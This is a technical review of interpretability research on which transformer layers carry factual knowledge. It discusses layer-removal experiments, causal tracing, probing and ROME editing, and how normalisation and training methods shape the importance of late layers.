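The comparison of test scores in Llama-3.1-8B described earlier was part of a larger experiment that removed seven or nine layers from Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. Each of seven search methods selected the layers by perplexity on C4 and, separately, by the commonsense questions. The table shows the median perplexity on C4 and the mean accuracy on six commonsense, science and reading tests across the seven methods.

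| Model | Layers removed | Perplexity, chosen by perplexity | Perplexity, chosen by commonsense | Accuracy, chosen by perplexity | Accuracy, chosen by commonsense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 7 | 16.7 | 41 | 56.7% | 59.3% |
| | 9 | 22.6 | 97 | 53.2% | 53.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7 | 16.7 | 200 | 58.2% | 60.0% |
| | 9 | 21.7 | 1,002 | 55.5% | 55.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 7 | 20.2 | 708 | 59.8% | 58.6% |
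| | 9 | 24.2 | 808 | 54.7% | 56.5% |

The intact models have perplexities between 8 and 14 and accuracies of 74% to 76%. Changing the objective multiplied perplexity by a factor of 2 to 46 but moved average accuracy by less than three points. In Qwen3-8B with seven layers removed, choosing the layers by perplexity gave better accuracy than choosing them by commonsense questions. This is surprising, because those questions came from the training sets of several tests of the same kind. The search method mattered about as much for accuracy, with differences of up to 7.5 points within one model and objective.

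The removed layers also differed, and those chosen by perplexity were more often adjacent. Kim and colleagues measured the agreement between two searches by dividing the number of layers that both removed by the number that at least one removed. Under the perplexity objective, this ratio averaged 0.63 in the Llama models and 0.36 in Qwen3-8B. Two random choices of seven layers from 36 would average about 0.11.

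The objective does not fully determine which layers are removed, especially in Qwen3-8B, where no layer was removed by all seven methods when they selected by perplexity. Kim and colleagues calculated agreement only within each objective. An agreement score between the two objectives would directly measure how much the choice of objective changes which layers are removed.

### The sign of the correlations

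Kim and colleagues also asked whether, among the seven methods, lower perplexity went with higher accuracy. When perplexity is the objective, the rank correlations they report are negative in five of six cases, with a median of −0.27. When commonsense questions are the objective, all six are positive, with a median of 0.55. A negative correlation between perplexity and accuracy would normally mean that models with lower perplexity are more accurate, but their tables show the opposite.

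For example, among the seven searches that used perplexity to choose seven layers to remove from Llama-3-8B, the one with the highest average perplexity, 22.55, also had the highest accuracy, 58.2%. The ordinary rank correlation across these searches is +0.78, but the published value is −0.78. The published signs are therefore reversed, as if lower perplexity counted as a higher rank. With ordinary signs, selecting by perplexity gives a median correlation of +0.27, so pruned models with lower perplexity tended to be slightly less accurate. Selecting by commonsense questions gives −0.55, so models with lower perplexity tended to be more accurate, as one would expect.

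Even the strongest of these correlations is fragile. With seven data points, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.79 to be significant at the 5% level, and the Llama-3-8B example has only five distinct points because two pairs of searches gave identical results. The ranking of the searches also depends mostly on BoolQ, a yes/no test whose score can change a lot if a pruned model just becomes more likely to answer "yes". BoolQ accuracy varied by 19 percentage points among these searches, and removing BoolQ changes the correlation from +0.78 to −0.19.

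Kim and colleagues describe the correlations as general trends and acknowledge that they used a single random seed. Several of their searches also started from the same single-layer scores, which may have made the results more alike. They changed the text and the measure of damage together, and measuring perplexity on the commonsense questions would help to separate the two effects. If that measurement selected nearly the same layers as perplexity on C4, the difference would come from comparing right answers with wrong ones rather than from the subject of the text.

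## Where individual facts are found by tracing, probing and editing

Removing layers doesn't show whether certain middle layers supply the facts that MMLU requires. Other methods follow a single fact through the model, from a name in the prompt to the answer. If those middle layers do supply the facts, these methods should identify the same layers.

### Tracing one fact

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced causal tracing, which compares three runs of a model on one prompt. An example prompt is "The Space Needle is in the city of", which the model should continue with "Seattle".

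In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally, and the researchers save the residual stream at every token and layer. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle", so the model loses track of what the sentence is about. In one example from Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, this cut the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. In the third run, the researchers corrupt the subject again, but at one token and one layer they overwrite the vector with the one saved from the clean run. The later layers then work from this mixture of clean and corrupted vectors. The effect of the restored vector is

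effect = p(answer, restored) − p(answer, corrupted).

If restoring one vector raised the probability of "Seattle" to 0.400, the effect of restoring it would be 0.399. Repeating the third run for every token and layer shows where restoring a clean vector can recover the answer.

Meng and colleagues averaged such maps over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the stream at the last token of the subject recovered the most at layer 15, 8.7 points. Restoring only the MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. Restoring vectors at the last token of the prompt also worked in late layers, as expected, because the model makes its prediction there.

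The vector at layer 15 contains everything that earlier layers have added, so recovery there does not show that layer 15 supplied the fact. To test the MLPs separately, Meng and colleagues restored a vector but kept the later MLP outputs for that token at their corrupted values. Restoring a vector in the lowest layers then had almost no effect, but restoring one in a higher layer still worked. The MLPs in between therefore seemed to turn the subject's name into information about the subject. Meng and colleagues proposed that middle-layer MLPs store facts and that attention in higher layers copies the result to the end of the prompt.

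The "middle" layer here is layer 15 of 48, which is at the end of the first third of the stack and only at the edge of the middle third that the knowledge proposition is about.

Tracing tests whether restoring one clean vector is enough to recover an answer when the subject is corrupted, while layer removal tests whether the model can do without a layer when everything else is intact. If layers 12 and 14 each add the same fact, for example, restoring either layer's output recovers the answer, but skipping just one of them does no harm.

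### How stable the traced location is

Averaging tracing results over many facts hides large differences between them. Hase and colleagues traced 652 facts in GPT-J, an open model with 28 layers. Many of the facts appeared to lie in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, while editing tools built on tracing usually change layers 4 to 9.

Tracing can point to different layers for the same fact when the prompt's wording changes. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), tracing the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris pointed to layer 12 for a prompt beginning "You can find the Eiffel Tower", layer 16 for one about what the tower is in the middle of, and layer 20 for one calling it an iconic structure. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that a formula and a verbal description of the same rule had their strongest effects in different layers.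 Instruction tuning also moved the peak in a Qwen3 model from layer 8 to layer 14, according to *Moir* (2026). *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) points out that many individual traces do not show the expected pattern.

Later work gives more support to the general outline. *Too Late to Recall* (2025) reports the same two sites in every language model tested, one in the early layers at the subject's tokens and the other in the middle to late layers at the end of the prompt. In the LLaVA models, which add image input to a language model, only the later site was active. The researchers suspect that these models cannot use the early MLPs to recall facts about what an image shows.

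The early site may not always consist of MLPs. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) studied 17 models in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* Restoring early MLP outputs had large effects in the GPT and Llama models, but in the Qwen models and the DeepSeek models built on Qwen, restoring early attention outputs also had large effects. For each type of sublayer, they then severed the layer where its effect was most concentrated. The table shows how much of the recovery disappeared.

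| Model | Attention severed | MLP severed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31% | 70% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 11% | 89% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 8% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0% | 84% |

By this test, attention hardly matters in the Qwen models. Choe and colleagues think that severing fails to suppress attention because information can reach its destination by other routes. A simpler reason may be that attention's output is already partly corrupted, so severing it changes little. Only one token's vector is clean in this test, and attention at that token also draws on the other subject tokens, which are still corrupted. The same bias would affect the original comparison by Meng and colleagues, who saw no comparable change when they severed attention.

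Choe and colleagues also set attention outputs at the last subject token to zero in five consecutive layers. In most of the Qwen models, doing this in the early layers left far fewer subject-related tokens among the model's most probable ones. They conclude that early attention in Qwen stores a substantial part of the facts. But early attention also combines the tokens of a name, and an MLP can hardly add facts about the Space Needle if the vector at "Needle" contains no information about "Space". Combining the name's tokens could therefore explain both the restoration results and the zeroing results.

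### From the subject to the answer

Tracing shows where a clean vector helps, but not how the answer reaches the end of the prompt. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) describes a sequence of steps by which this happens in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. One of the paper's prompts is "Beats Music is owned by", which should continue with "Apple".

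First, the model adds related information to its representation of the subject. Geva and colleagues applied the logit lens to the vector at the last subject token and measured what share of the 50 most probable tokens occurred in Wikipedia passages about the subject. For "Iron Man", these tokens included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". In GPT-2 XL, the share was 4% for the average of the subject's embeddings and approached 50% in the upper layers. Cancelling the MLP outputs at that token in ten consecutive early layers reduced the share by about 88%, while cancelling attention outputs reduced it by less than 30%.

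Information about the relation, here "is owned by", then moves to the last token of the prompt, and information about the subject follows. To find out when this happens, the researchers prevented the last token from attending to chosen earlier tokens in a few neighbouring layers. Blocking attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other tokens lowered it by 35–45%, and the critical layers were earlier.

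Finally, attention selects the answer. For 68% of prompts, at least one attention sublayer added a vector at the last token in which the model's answer ranked first under the logit lens. In the subject's own vector, the answer ranked only about 1,000th on average, so attention does more than copy the most prominent property. In about 30% of these cases in GPT-2 XL and 39% in GPT-J, the weights of a single attention head linked the subject to the answer. Those heads were mostly in layers 24 to 45 of GPT-2 XL. These findings revise the account by Meng and colleagues, because the MLPs that add facts include very early ones and later attention heads appear to store some associations themselves. But the logit lens is only approximate, especially in early layers.

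Geva and colleagues cancelled MLP outputs at only one token, so the model could process the rest of the prompt normally. Their results suggest that early layers contribute to factual recall and that a claim about which layers matter for knowledge tasks is incomplete without them.

The final step seems to conflict with the removal experiments. If late attention selects the answer, removing late layers should ruin factual recall, yet Llama-3.1-8B kept nearly all of its MMLU score without a deep block. This may be because MMLU lists the answer, so the model has to recognise it rather than produce it. Llama may also select answers earlier in the stack than GPT-2 XL does. Redundancy could explain why no single layer was essential for TriviaQA. In GPT-2 XL, an average of 2.15 attention sublayers per prompt ranked the answer first, so another can often select it if one is missing.

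### Why direct effects favour late layers

A study of individual neurons produces a much later map. Yu and Ananiadou (2023), in *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, scored parts of Llama-7B and GPT-2 Large on questions whose answers were languages, capitals, countries, colours, numbers or months. If h is the residual stream before a neuron's contribution v, the neuron's score for the correct token w is

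score = log p(w | h + v) − log p(w | h).

Both probabilities come from the logit lens. The highest-scoring layers were all deep. Setting ten of the highest-scoring MLP neurons in Llama-7B to zero reduced the average probability of the right answer from 21.5% to 9.2%, so the score identifies neurons that the answer depends on.

But this measure captures only a neuron's direct effect on the output. For example, an early MLP might add a vector meaning "in Seattle" in a form that the final matrix cannot decode, and a late attention head might convert it into a higher logit for "Seattle". The early MLP would score zero and the whole effect would be attributed to the head, although removing either one would lose the answer. The measure favors late layers because their outputs pass through little or no further processing before they become logits.

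It also matters whether neurons are scored by the rise in probability or in log probability. Adding 2 to a token's logit raises its probability from 0.001 to 0.007, or from 0.50 to 0.88. The rise in probability is about 60 times larger in the second case, but the log probability rises more in the first, by 1.99 compared with 0.57. Answers usually become probable late in the stack, so scoring by the rise in probability favours the last layers even more. In Llama-7B, whose layers Yu and Ananiadou number from 0 to 31, scoring by probability selected neurons in layers 23 to 31, while scoring by log probability selected neurons in layers 17 to 31.

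The layers this study calls "deep" also include part of the middle third. For questions about languages, five of the ten highest-scoring sublayers in Llama-7B lie between layers 16 and 20.

Yu and Ananiadou also looked for earlier contributors, "query neurons" whose output activates the high-scoring neurons. They ranked candidates by the inner product between a neuron's output and the input direction that a high-scoring neuron responds to. Many were in early and middle MLPs. Disabling 1,000 query neurons for each question lowered the probability of the answer by about 95% in both models, while disabling 1,000 random neurons lowered it by about 1%. The neuron results fit the recall sequence much better when they include these indirect effects.

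### Reading a fact before the model expresses it

A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict a property from a language model's internal vectors. Lei and Cooper (2025), in *The Representation and Recall of Interwoven Structured Knowledge in LLMs*, used probes on several Llama models to study the first 50 chemical elements. They wrote 11 versions of prompts such as "The atomic number of Mg is", saved the vector at the last token after each layer, and fitted

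predicted value = w · h + b,

where w and b are specific to the layer and the property. Middle layers already gave accurate predictions of numerical properties. Yet when Lei and Cooper applied the logit lens to Llama-3-8B, the probability of "12", the atomic number of magnesium, rose only in the later layers. Information about the number was present well before the model was ready to write it.

The later layers kept less of the information when the next word did not require it. When the prompt was a question, whose answer could begin with "The", the probes became much less accurate in late layers. The middle layers also contained properties that the prompt had not mentioned. For example, a probe could read an element's group (its column in the periodic table) from a prompt about its atomic number, though less accurately in late layers.

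These results fit the idea that middle layers hold knowledge, but a successful probe does not show that the model uses the information the probe extracts. The direction w is learned when the probe is trained, and later layers may not use it. With 50 elements and 11 wordings of each, a probe could also succeed on an element because it was trained on the same element in another wording. Meng and colleagues preferred interventions for a related reason, which is that probe results may not reflect the model's behaviour.

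A probe can also find information at a layer that did not add it, because the residual stream carries information forward. If layer 15 adds a number, a probe can still read it after layer 40, even if layer 40 does nothing and removing it would have no effect.

Lei and Cooper intervened in Llama-3.1-70B, which has 80 layers. They modelled the elements as points on a spiral, predicted the vector for a missing element, and inserted it at layer 20. With the two best spirals, the model's answer was within 2 of the right atomic number for 70% and 72% of elements. When they shuffled the atomic numbers, this fell to 10%. The model therefore uses at least some of this structure. Some of it is not specific to chemistry, since a prompt about ordinary numbers still gave 48%.

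Layer 20 of 80 is in the first third. After layer 30 the intervention quickly stopped working, partly because the model no longer answered with a number. Lei and Cooper suggest that by then other tokens had determined the answer, so replacing the vector at one token was too late to change it.

### Editing a fact in the wrong place

Another way to test a location is to change the weights there. Meng and colleagues did this with Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which treats the last matrix of an MLP, W, as a memory. An input k represents the subject, and the output Wk contains what the model recalls about it. To replace the output with a new one, v, ROME changes the matrix to

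W_new = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / [(C⁻¹k)ᵀk],

where C describes the inputs that the matrix normally receives. For the input k, the added term is exactly v − Wk, so the output becomes v. For most other inputs, the change is designed to be small.

After editing, GPT-2 XL gave the new, false answer a higher probability than the true one almost every time, and in 96% of cases when the prompt was reworded. Edits generalised best around layer 18, close to the peak that tracing found at layer 15. Meng and colleagues took these results as confirmation that they had found where the model stores facts.

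Hase and colleagues asked whether the agreement also holds for individual facts. If tracing locates a particular fact in layer 6, an edit to layer 6 should work especially well for that fact. They edited each of the 652 facts at nine different layers of GPT-J and measured

rewrite score = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before),

where p is the probability of the new answer. A score of 1 means that the edit made the new answer certain.

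At layer 6, which ROME edits by default in GPT-J, facts with larger tracing effects were slightly harder to edit, with a correlation of −0.13. At most other layers the correlation was near zero. Hase and colleagues then calculated how much of the variation in rewrite scores each variable explained.

| Information used | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Which layer they edited | 94.7% |
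| Both | 94.8% |

This comparison somewhat exaggerates the contrast. ROME averaged above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so the layer explains the variation mainly by separating one poor layer from eight excellent ones, and little variation is left for tracing to explain. But tracing also added little across four editing methods and five kinds of edit. The layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and adding the tracing effect never raised the share explained by more than 3.2 percentage points.

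Knowing where a fact is might help more with erasing it than with inserting a new one, so the researchers also tested erasing and strengthening facts. Tracing was no more useful for these edits. The clearest positive relationship came from an artificial task that closely imitates tracing, in which they trained the model to give the right answer despite a corrupted subject. Even there, tracing explained only about 3% more of the variation in editing success. The results were similar in GPT-2 XL, with another dataset and with other measures of success.

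Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact and that some happen to do so. An edit to one layer can then override what other layers contribute. They argue that the best place to change an answer is a separate question from where the intact model carries the fact, so a successful edit cannot confirm a traced location. They do not conclude that tracing is wrong about where the intact model carries factual information.

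Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, took this criticism further, although they studied truthfulness in general rather than individual facts. In a 7-billion-parameter model with 1,024 attention heads, they used probes to choose 16 heads that seemed to represent truthfulness. Editing these heads with a standard method worked much better than editing random ones. But when Wang and Veitch searched for the best possible edit to each set of heads, random heads were often just as good. They also tried editing single heads, using 24 chosen at random. Five of these edits each made the model about as truthful as fine-tuning all the layers did, and none of the five heads had a high probe accuracy.

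### Replies and later work

Changing an answer may be too weak a standard, because an edited model can give the new answer to one prompt and still contain the old fact. According to *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, ROME edits often fail to carry over to reversed statements and synonyms. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) uses stricter tests on Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, such as asking for the old answer in other ways and retraining the model on some of the facts it should have lost. Edits to the components that look up facts about a subject were more robust than edits to components chosen by tracing effects on the output. The latter edits mostly changed how the model extracts an answer. On this evidence, location can matter for removing a fact if researchers first identify the right mechanism.

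Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, help to explain why tracing seemed useful in the first place. They edited facts at every layer of GPT-2 XL, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-3-12B, and compared the best layer for each fact with the best single layer for all facts. The fixed layer usually did nearly as well, with most success rates above 95%. The gap was largest on a set of biographical texts:

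| Model | Best layer for each fact | Best fixed layer | Layer chosen by tracing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 89.0% | 82.6% | 68.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 93.0% | 85.4% | 68.2% |

The first column probably overstates the benefit of choosing a layer for each fact, because picking the best of many attempts after seeing the results also favours lucky ones. The best fixed layers varied much more between models than between datasets. In a separate comparison, layers chosen by tracing did better than random ones. Tracing may therefore show roughly which region of a model is easy to edit, which would explain the agreement between averages that Meng and colleagues observed. But it may not identify the best layer for a particular fact.

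Researchers still use tracing to choose where to edit, but some now check the choice directly. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) edits layers 3 to 10 of Gemma-2-2B, where the effects of severing MLPs and severing attention differed most. It checks this choice by comparing editing results for eight ranges of layers.

*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compares tracing with editing and ablation in models that fill in masked tokens instead of always predicting the next one. In LLaDA, the layers with the largest tracing effects were also the best to edit, with a correlation of 0.98. In Dream, the correlation was only 0.33, because edits still worked in later layers where tracing effects had faded. These correlations compare averages for groups of layers, so even the 0.98 does not contradict what Hase and colleagues found for individual facts.

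In both models, ablating (disabling) MLPs damaged factual recall most at about the same tokens and layers that tracing had identified. Tracing and ablation can therefore give similar results when they target the same component and test the same facts. Removing a whole layer and scoring the model on MMLU changes both the component and the test.

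## How architecture and training shape the map

Two models can have different layer-importance maps even under the same ablation. Removing a deep block of about a quarter of the layers left Llama-3.1-8B's MMLU score nearly intact but reduced Gemma-3-4B's to chance level. Such differences can come from a model's design or training. The position of the normalisation step has received the most attention, because it may explain why exam scores in many models barely depend on the late layers.

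### How normalisation can weaken late layers

Most current models normalise only the copy of the residual stream that each sublayer reads, a design known as Pre-LN. The original transformer used Post-LN, which normalises the stream itself after every addition. If LN stands for normalisation and f_l for what sublayer l computes, then

Pre-LN: h_l = h_(l-1) + f_l(LN(h_(l-1)))

Post-LN: h_l = LN(h_(l-1) + f_l(h_(l-1))).

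Under Pre-LN nothing shrinks the stream, so it grows with depth. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) explains this with a calculation. If every layer adds a vector of length 1 in an independent random direction, the squared lengths add up, and after L layers the stream has a length of about √L. Another vector of length 1, at right angles to the stream, turns it by 27 degrees after four layers but by only 7 degrees after 64. A late layer must therefore add a longer vector to have as much influence as an early one. In trained models, layer outputs do grow with depth, which partly compensates for the longer stream.

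Sun, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, use derivatives to make a similar argument. For a Pre-LN sublayer,

∂h_l/∂h_(l-1) = I + (∂f_l/∂LN) × (∂LN/∂h_(l-1)).

The identity matrix I passes a small change in the input through unchanged. Normalisation divides the stream by its typical size σ, so the second term shrinks roughly as 1/σ. As the stream grows, each layer therefore comes closer to copying its input.

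How weak the late layers become depends on how fast the stream grows. Sun, Song and colleagues show that its variance, σ², grows at least linearly and at most exponentially with depth. If the growth is exponential, the derivative of the whole stack stays below a fixed limit however many layers it has, so very late layers contribute almost nothing even as a group. But their own formula for the variance implies slower growth. Up to a constant factor, it is

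σ_l² = σ_1² × (1 + 1/σ_1) × (1 + 1/σ_2) × … × (1 + 1/σ_(l-1)).

Each step adds σ to the variance, so σ grows linearly and the variance quadratically. The 40th layer departs from the identity half as much as the 20th, but layers 41 to 80 together depart about as much as layers 21 to 40. The formula supports the claim that individual late layers are weak, but not that late layers are useless as a group. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) repeats the result but explicitly assumes exponential growth.

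A derivative close to the identity doesn't prove that a layer is unnecessary, because a layer that only adds a constant, such as a massive activation, has a derivative of exactly I.

The experiments are more convincing than the derivation. Sun, Song and colleagues trained two 130-million-parameter models that differed only in normalisation, removed each layer in turn and measured accuracy on ARC-Easy. Removing any one of most layers after the first made little difference in the Pre-LN model, whereas the Post-LN model depended on its late layers and could do without its early ones. They saw the same contrast between released models. Qwen3, Llama-2 and DeepSeek models, which use Pre-LN, usually kept their MMLU scores when a single layer beyond about the 18th was removed, while BERT-Large, an older Post-LN model, depended more on its late layers in a reading test. The comparison with BERT is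 weaker evidence because BERT differs from the other models in many other ways.

### A correction with mixed results

Sun, Song and colleagues propose LayerNorm Scaling, which multiplies the output of layer normalisation in layer l by 1/√l. In a small model, this kept the variance in the last layer at about 25 instead of 175. It lowered perplexity from 17.02 to 15.71 in a model with 1 billion parameters, and loss from 2.69 to 2.50 nats in one with 7 billion. In the 130-million-parameter model, removing late layers reduced ARC-Easy accuracy more with the scaling than without it, which was the intended effect.

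The paper's equations do not explain this improvement. With the scaling, the main term in each layer's departure from the identity is proportional to 1/(l × σ_l). Because σ_l grows at least as fast as √l, these terms shrink quickly enough that their sum stays bounded at any depth. The derivative of the whole stack therefore stays bounded too, which the paper treats as a problem in ordinary Pre-LN models.

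Later experiments also cast doubt on the explanation. Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2025), in *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?*, trained models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters. The models with LayerNorm Scaling reached their final predictions at earlier layers than ordinary models did, so they seemed to use their late layers less.

Growing the model during training had the opposite effect. The MIDAS method starts training with a few layers and repeatedly inserts a copy of the middle four. LIDAS, a variant by Kapl and colleagues, chooses the layers to copy slightly differently. On one reasoning exercise, the ordinary 1.7-billion-parameter model reached its final accuracy by layer 18, while the grown models kept improving up to the last layer. Skipping late layers also hurt the grown models more than the ordinary one. The table gives results for the 1.7-billion-parameter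 models, with all scores except the loss in percent.

| Training | Loss | Factual questions | Maths word problems | Reasoning exercises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.96 | 18.6 | 13.8 | 34.8 |
| LayerNorm Scaling | 1.97 | 18.6 | 11.0 | 44.4 |
| MIDAS | 1.97 | 18.5 | 16.1 | 40.9 |
| LIDAS | 1.96 | 19.1 | 18.6 | 47.3 |

The four models have nearly the same loss and factual recall, but the grown ones reason better. Greater use of late layers therefore seems to help reasoning without adding factual knowledge. LayerNorm Scaling complicates this interpretation because it also improved performance on the reasoning exercises.

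LayerNorm Scaling's perplexity advantage disappeared in the larger of Kapl and colleagues' models, possibly because they trained that model on about 235 tokens per parameter, compared with nine for Sun, Song and colleagues' billion-parameter model. The method may also fail in very deep models. *LayerRoPE* (2026) reports that loss with LayerNorm Scaling worsened beyond 96 layers, whereas loss with ordinary Pre-LN kept improving up to 256. The problem remained when the researchers tuned LayerNorm Scaling's learning rate separately.

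### The Keel comparison

If Pre-LN weakens late layers, a different normalisation should strengthen them. Post-LN is one alternative, but deep Post-LN models are hard to train because their early layers receive very little gradient, the signal that training uses to adjust weights. When a sublayer adds a vector about as long as the residual stream and at right angles to it, the sum is about √2 times as long. Normalisation divides the sum by √2 and shrinks the gradient by the same factor. Over the 24 sublayers of a 12-layer model, the gradient shrinks to about 1/4,000 of its original size. This could explain why early layers were dispensable in the small Post-LN model.

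Chen and Wei avoid this problem with a Post-LN design called Keel:

h_l = LN(α × h_(l-1) + f_l(LN(h_(l-1)))).

Here the existing stream is multiplied by α, which equals the number of sublayers. The stream therefore far outweighs what each sublayer adds to it, and normalisation barely shrinks the gradient. The total reduction across 160 sublayers is about 0.3%.

Chen and Wei trained a Pre-LN model and a Keel model on the same 250 billion tokens, then removed each layer in turn and measured the rise in perplexity. The first layer was critical in both models, and after it the damage from removing a layer grew with depth. The models differed mainly in the early layers, where each removal did more damage in Keel. Chen and Wei conclude that Pre-LN makes shallow layers redundant and that Keel uses more of them.

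This is almost the reverse of the Curse of Depth. The different tests may explain part of the conflict. Sun, Song and colleagues measured accuracy on MMLU and ARC-Easy, and late layers can affect perplexity without affecting exam scores. But layers that nearly copy their input should matter little for perplexity too, so the Keel comparison counts against the strong version of the theory. That evidence is limited because the comparison involves only one model of each kind, and damage was measured as the absolute rise in perplexity, which also depends on each model's starting perplexity.

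In another experiment, Chen and Wei compared three models with 3 billion parameters each. They count sublayers as layers, so the table halves their numbers.

| Model | Layers | MMLU | GSM8K | ARC-Easy | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-LN, deep and narrow | 256 | 52.9% | 38.1% | 74.0% | 63.5% |
| Pre-LN, shallow and wide | 64 | 51.5% | 35.3% | 75.2% | 65.5% |
| Keel, deep and narrow | 256 | 56.3% | 43.8% | 77.1% | 65.7% |

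The wide Pre-LN model had a clearly lower training loss than the deep one but scored lower on MMLU and GSM8K. A model's shape can therefore make loss and exam scores diverge, even with no layers removed. MMLU and ARC-Easy moved in opposite directions, as they did in the layer-removal experiments.

### Gradient fan-in

Ahmad, Cao and Yun (2026), in *CascadeFormer*, propose that late layers are weak because they learn from a less varied signal. Let g_l be the gradient of the loss with respect to the stream entering layer l, and J_k the derivative of what layer k adds. In a Pre-LN model with N layers,

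g_l = g_(N+1) + J_lᵀ g_(l+1) + … + J_Nᵀ g_(N+1).

The gradient at layer l is a sum with one term for the direct path to the output and one for each layer from l onwards. The number of terms is

fan-in = N − l + 2.

In an eight-layer model, the first layer has a fan-in of 9 and the last a fan-in of 2. Ahmad and colleagues argue that the problem is that late layers' gradients lack variety, not that they are small, so enlarging them should not help.

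One study tested whether layers with larger gradients during training matter more for perplexity. It trained a 16-layer model with 1.2 billion parameters on 7 billion tokens and summed the size of each layer's gradients throughout training. It then skipped each layer and measured the rise in perplexity. Layers with larger total gradients tended to matter more, with a rank correlation of 0.62. The correlation was 0.99 in LayerSkip, a design that also applies a training loss to intermediate layers, but that design favours early layers by construction.

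Ahmad and colleagues then rescaled the gradients to the same size in every layer, which made the late layers even less important. In an eight-layer model, they instead ran the last four layers two, three, three and five times respectively in each pass, reusing the same weights. This raised the last layer's fan-in from 2 to 20. As the theory predicts, the repeated layers became more important than the first four.

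Neither experiment is decisive. The optimiser, AdamW, already divides each weight's gradient by its recent typical size, so equalising the gradients changes the updates less than it seems to. In the repetition test, if skipping a repeated layer removes all of its repeats, the ablation deletes up to five steps of computation instead of one. This alone could make the layer look more important, regardless of its gradients.

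The theory also suggests that late layers need less capacity. Ahmad and colleagues trained a model with progressively fewer attention heads in deeper layers. It reached a perplexity of 17.84, the same as a uniform model trained with about as much compute, and responded 8.6% faster. A model can often work well with fewer layers if it is trained that way from the start. A uniform 12-layer model reached a perplexity of 18.8, while the best way of removing four layers from the trained 16-layer model left it at 59.8. Most of the damage from removal therefore comes from the remaining layers having adapted to the removed ones, rather than from having only 12 layers.

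### Where the explanations conflict

Stream growth and gradient fan-in both predict weak late layers in Pre-LN models, but their predictions differ for Post-LN. The fan-in count depends on the connections between layers, not on where the model normalises. Fan-in therefore predicts similar maps for the two small models that Sun, Song and colleagues trained, but their maps were nearly opposite. This result shows that fan-in alone cannot explain differences between architectures, but it does not refute Ahmad and colleagues, who limit their methods to Pre-LN.

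Neither explanation easily accounts for the grown models. They end up with the same architecture as the ordinary model, so they have the same fan-in and nothing extra to limit the residual stream's growth, yet they use their late layers more. One possible reason is that their last layers first learned to predict text in a much shallower model, which needed them.

Perplexity maps also differ between studies. Ahmad and colleagues found that layer importance tended to fall with depth, while Chen and Wei found that it rose after the first layer, even though both studies mapped Pre-LN models by skipping one layer at a time. Training length is one possible explanation, since Chen and Wei used about 35 times as many training tokens. Late layers might become important for perplexity only after long training. Mapping a single model at several points during its training would test this.

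Depth could matter too. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* compares Pre-LN models of different depths and reports that the deeper models' layers are less effective and more redundant. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) instead finds that larger models make effective use of about the same share of their layers as smaller ones. The two results may be compatible, because larger models are usually wider as well as deeper.

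### Differences between model families

Pre-LN models also differ among themselves. Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locality-Aware Redundancy Pruning for LLM Depth Compression*, measured the cosine similarity between the streams entering every pair of layers and calculated

locality score = −log₂(average similarity over all pairs).

A high score means that only nearby layers have similar inputs, while a low score means that distant layers do too. Llama-3.1-8B had the highest score, 1.149, and Qwen3-14B the lowest, 0.644.

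They then grouped layers by similarity and removed some from each group, without repairing the model afterward. The table shows the scores converted back to average similarities, along with perplexities on WikiText-2.

| Model | Average similarity | Layers removed | Intact | Removed by Block Influence | Removed by group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.45 | 7 of 32 | 6.2 | 63.4 | 27.9 |
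| OLMo-3-7B | 0.52 | 7 of 32 | 9.9 | 24.3 | 18.7 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 0.53 | 11 of 40 | 5.8 | 161.8 | 22.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.62 | 7 of 36 | 9.7 | 231.0 | 22.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.64 | 11 of 40 | 8.6 | 122.1 | 27.1 |

Grouping helped every model, but the locality score does not predict by how much. OLMo and Mistral-Nemo have almost the same average similarity, yet grouping reduced the loss by 0.26 nats in OLMo and 1.96 in Mistral-Nemo. The larger share of layers removed from Mistral-Nemo may explain some of the difference. Grouping may also help simply because it spreads out the removed layers, which usually damages an unrepaired model less than removing adjacent layers.

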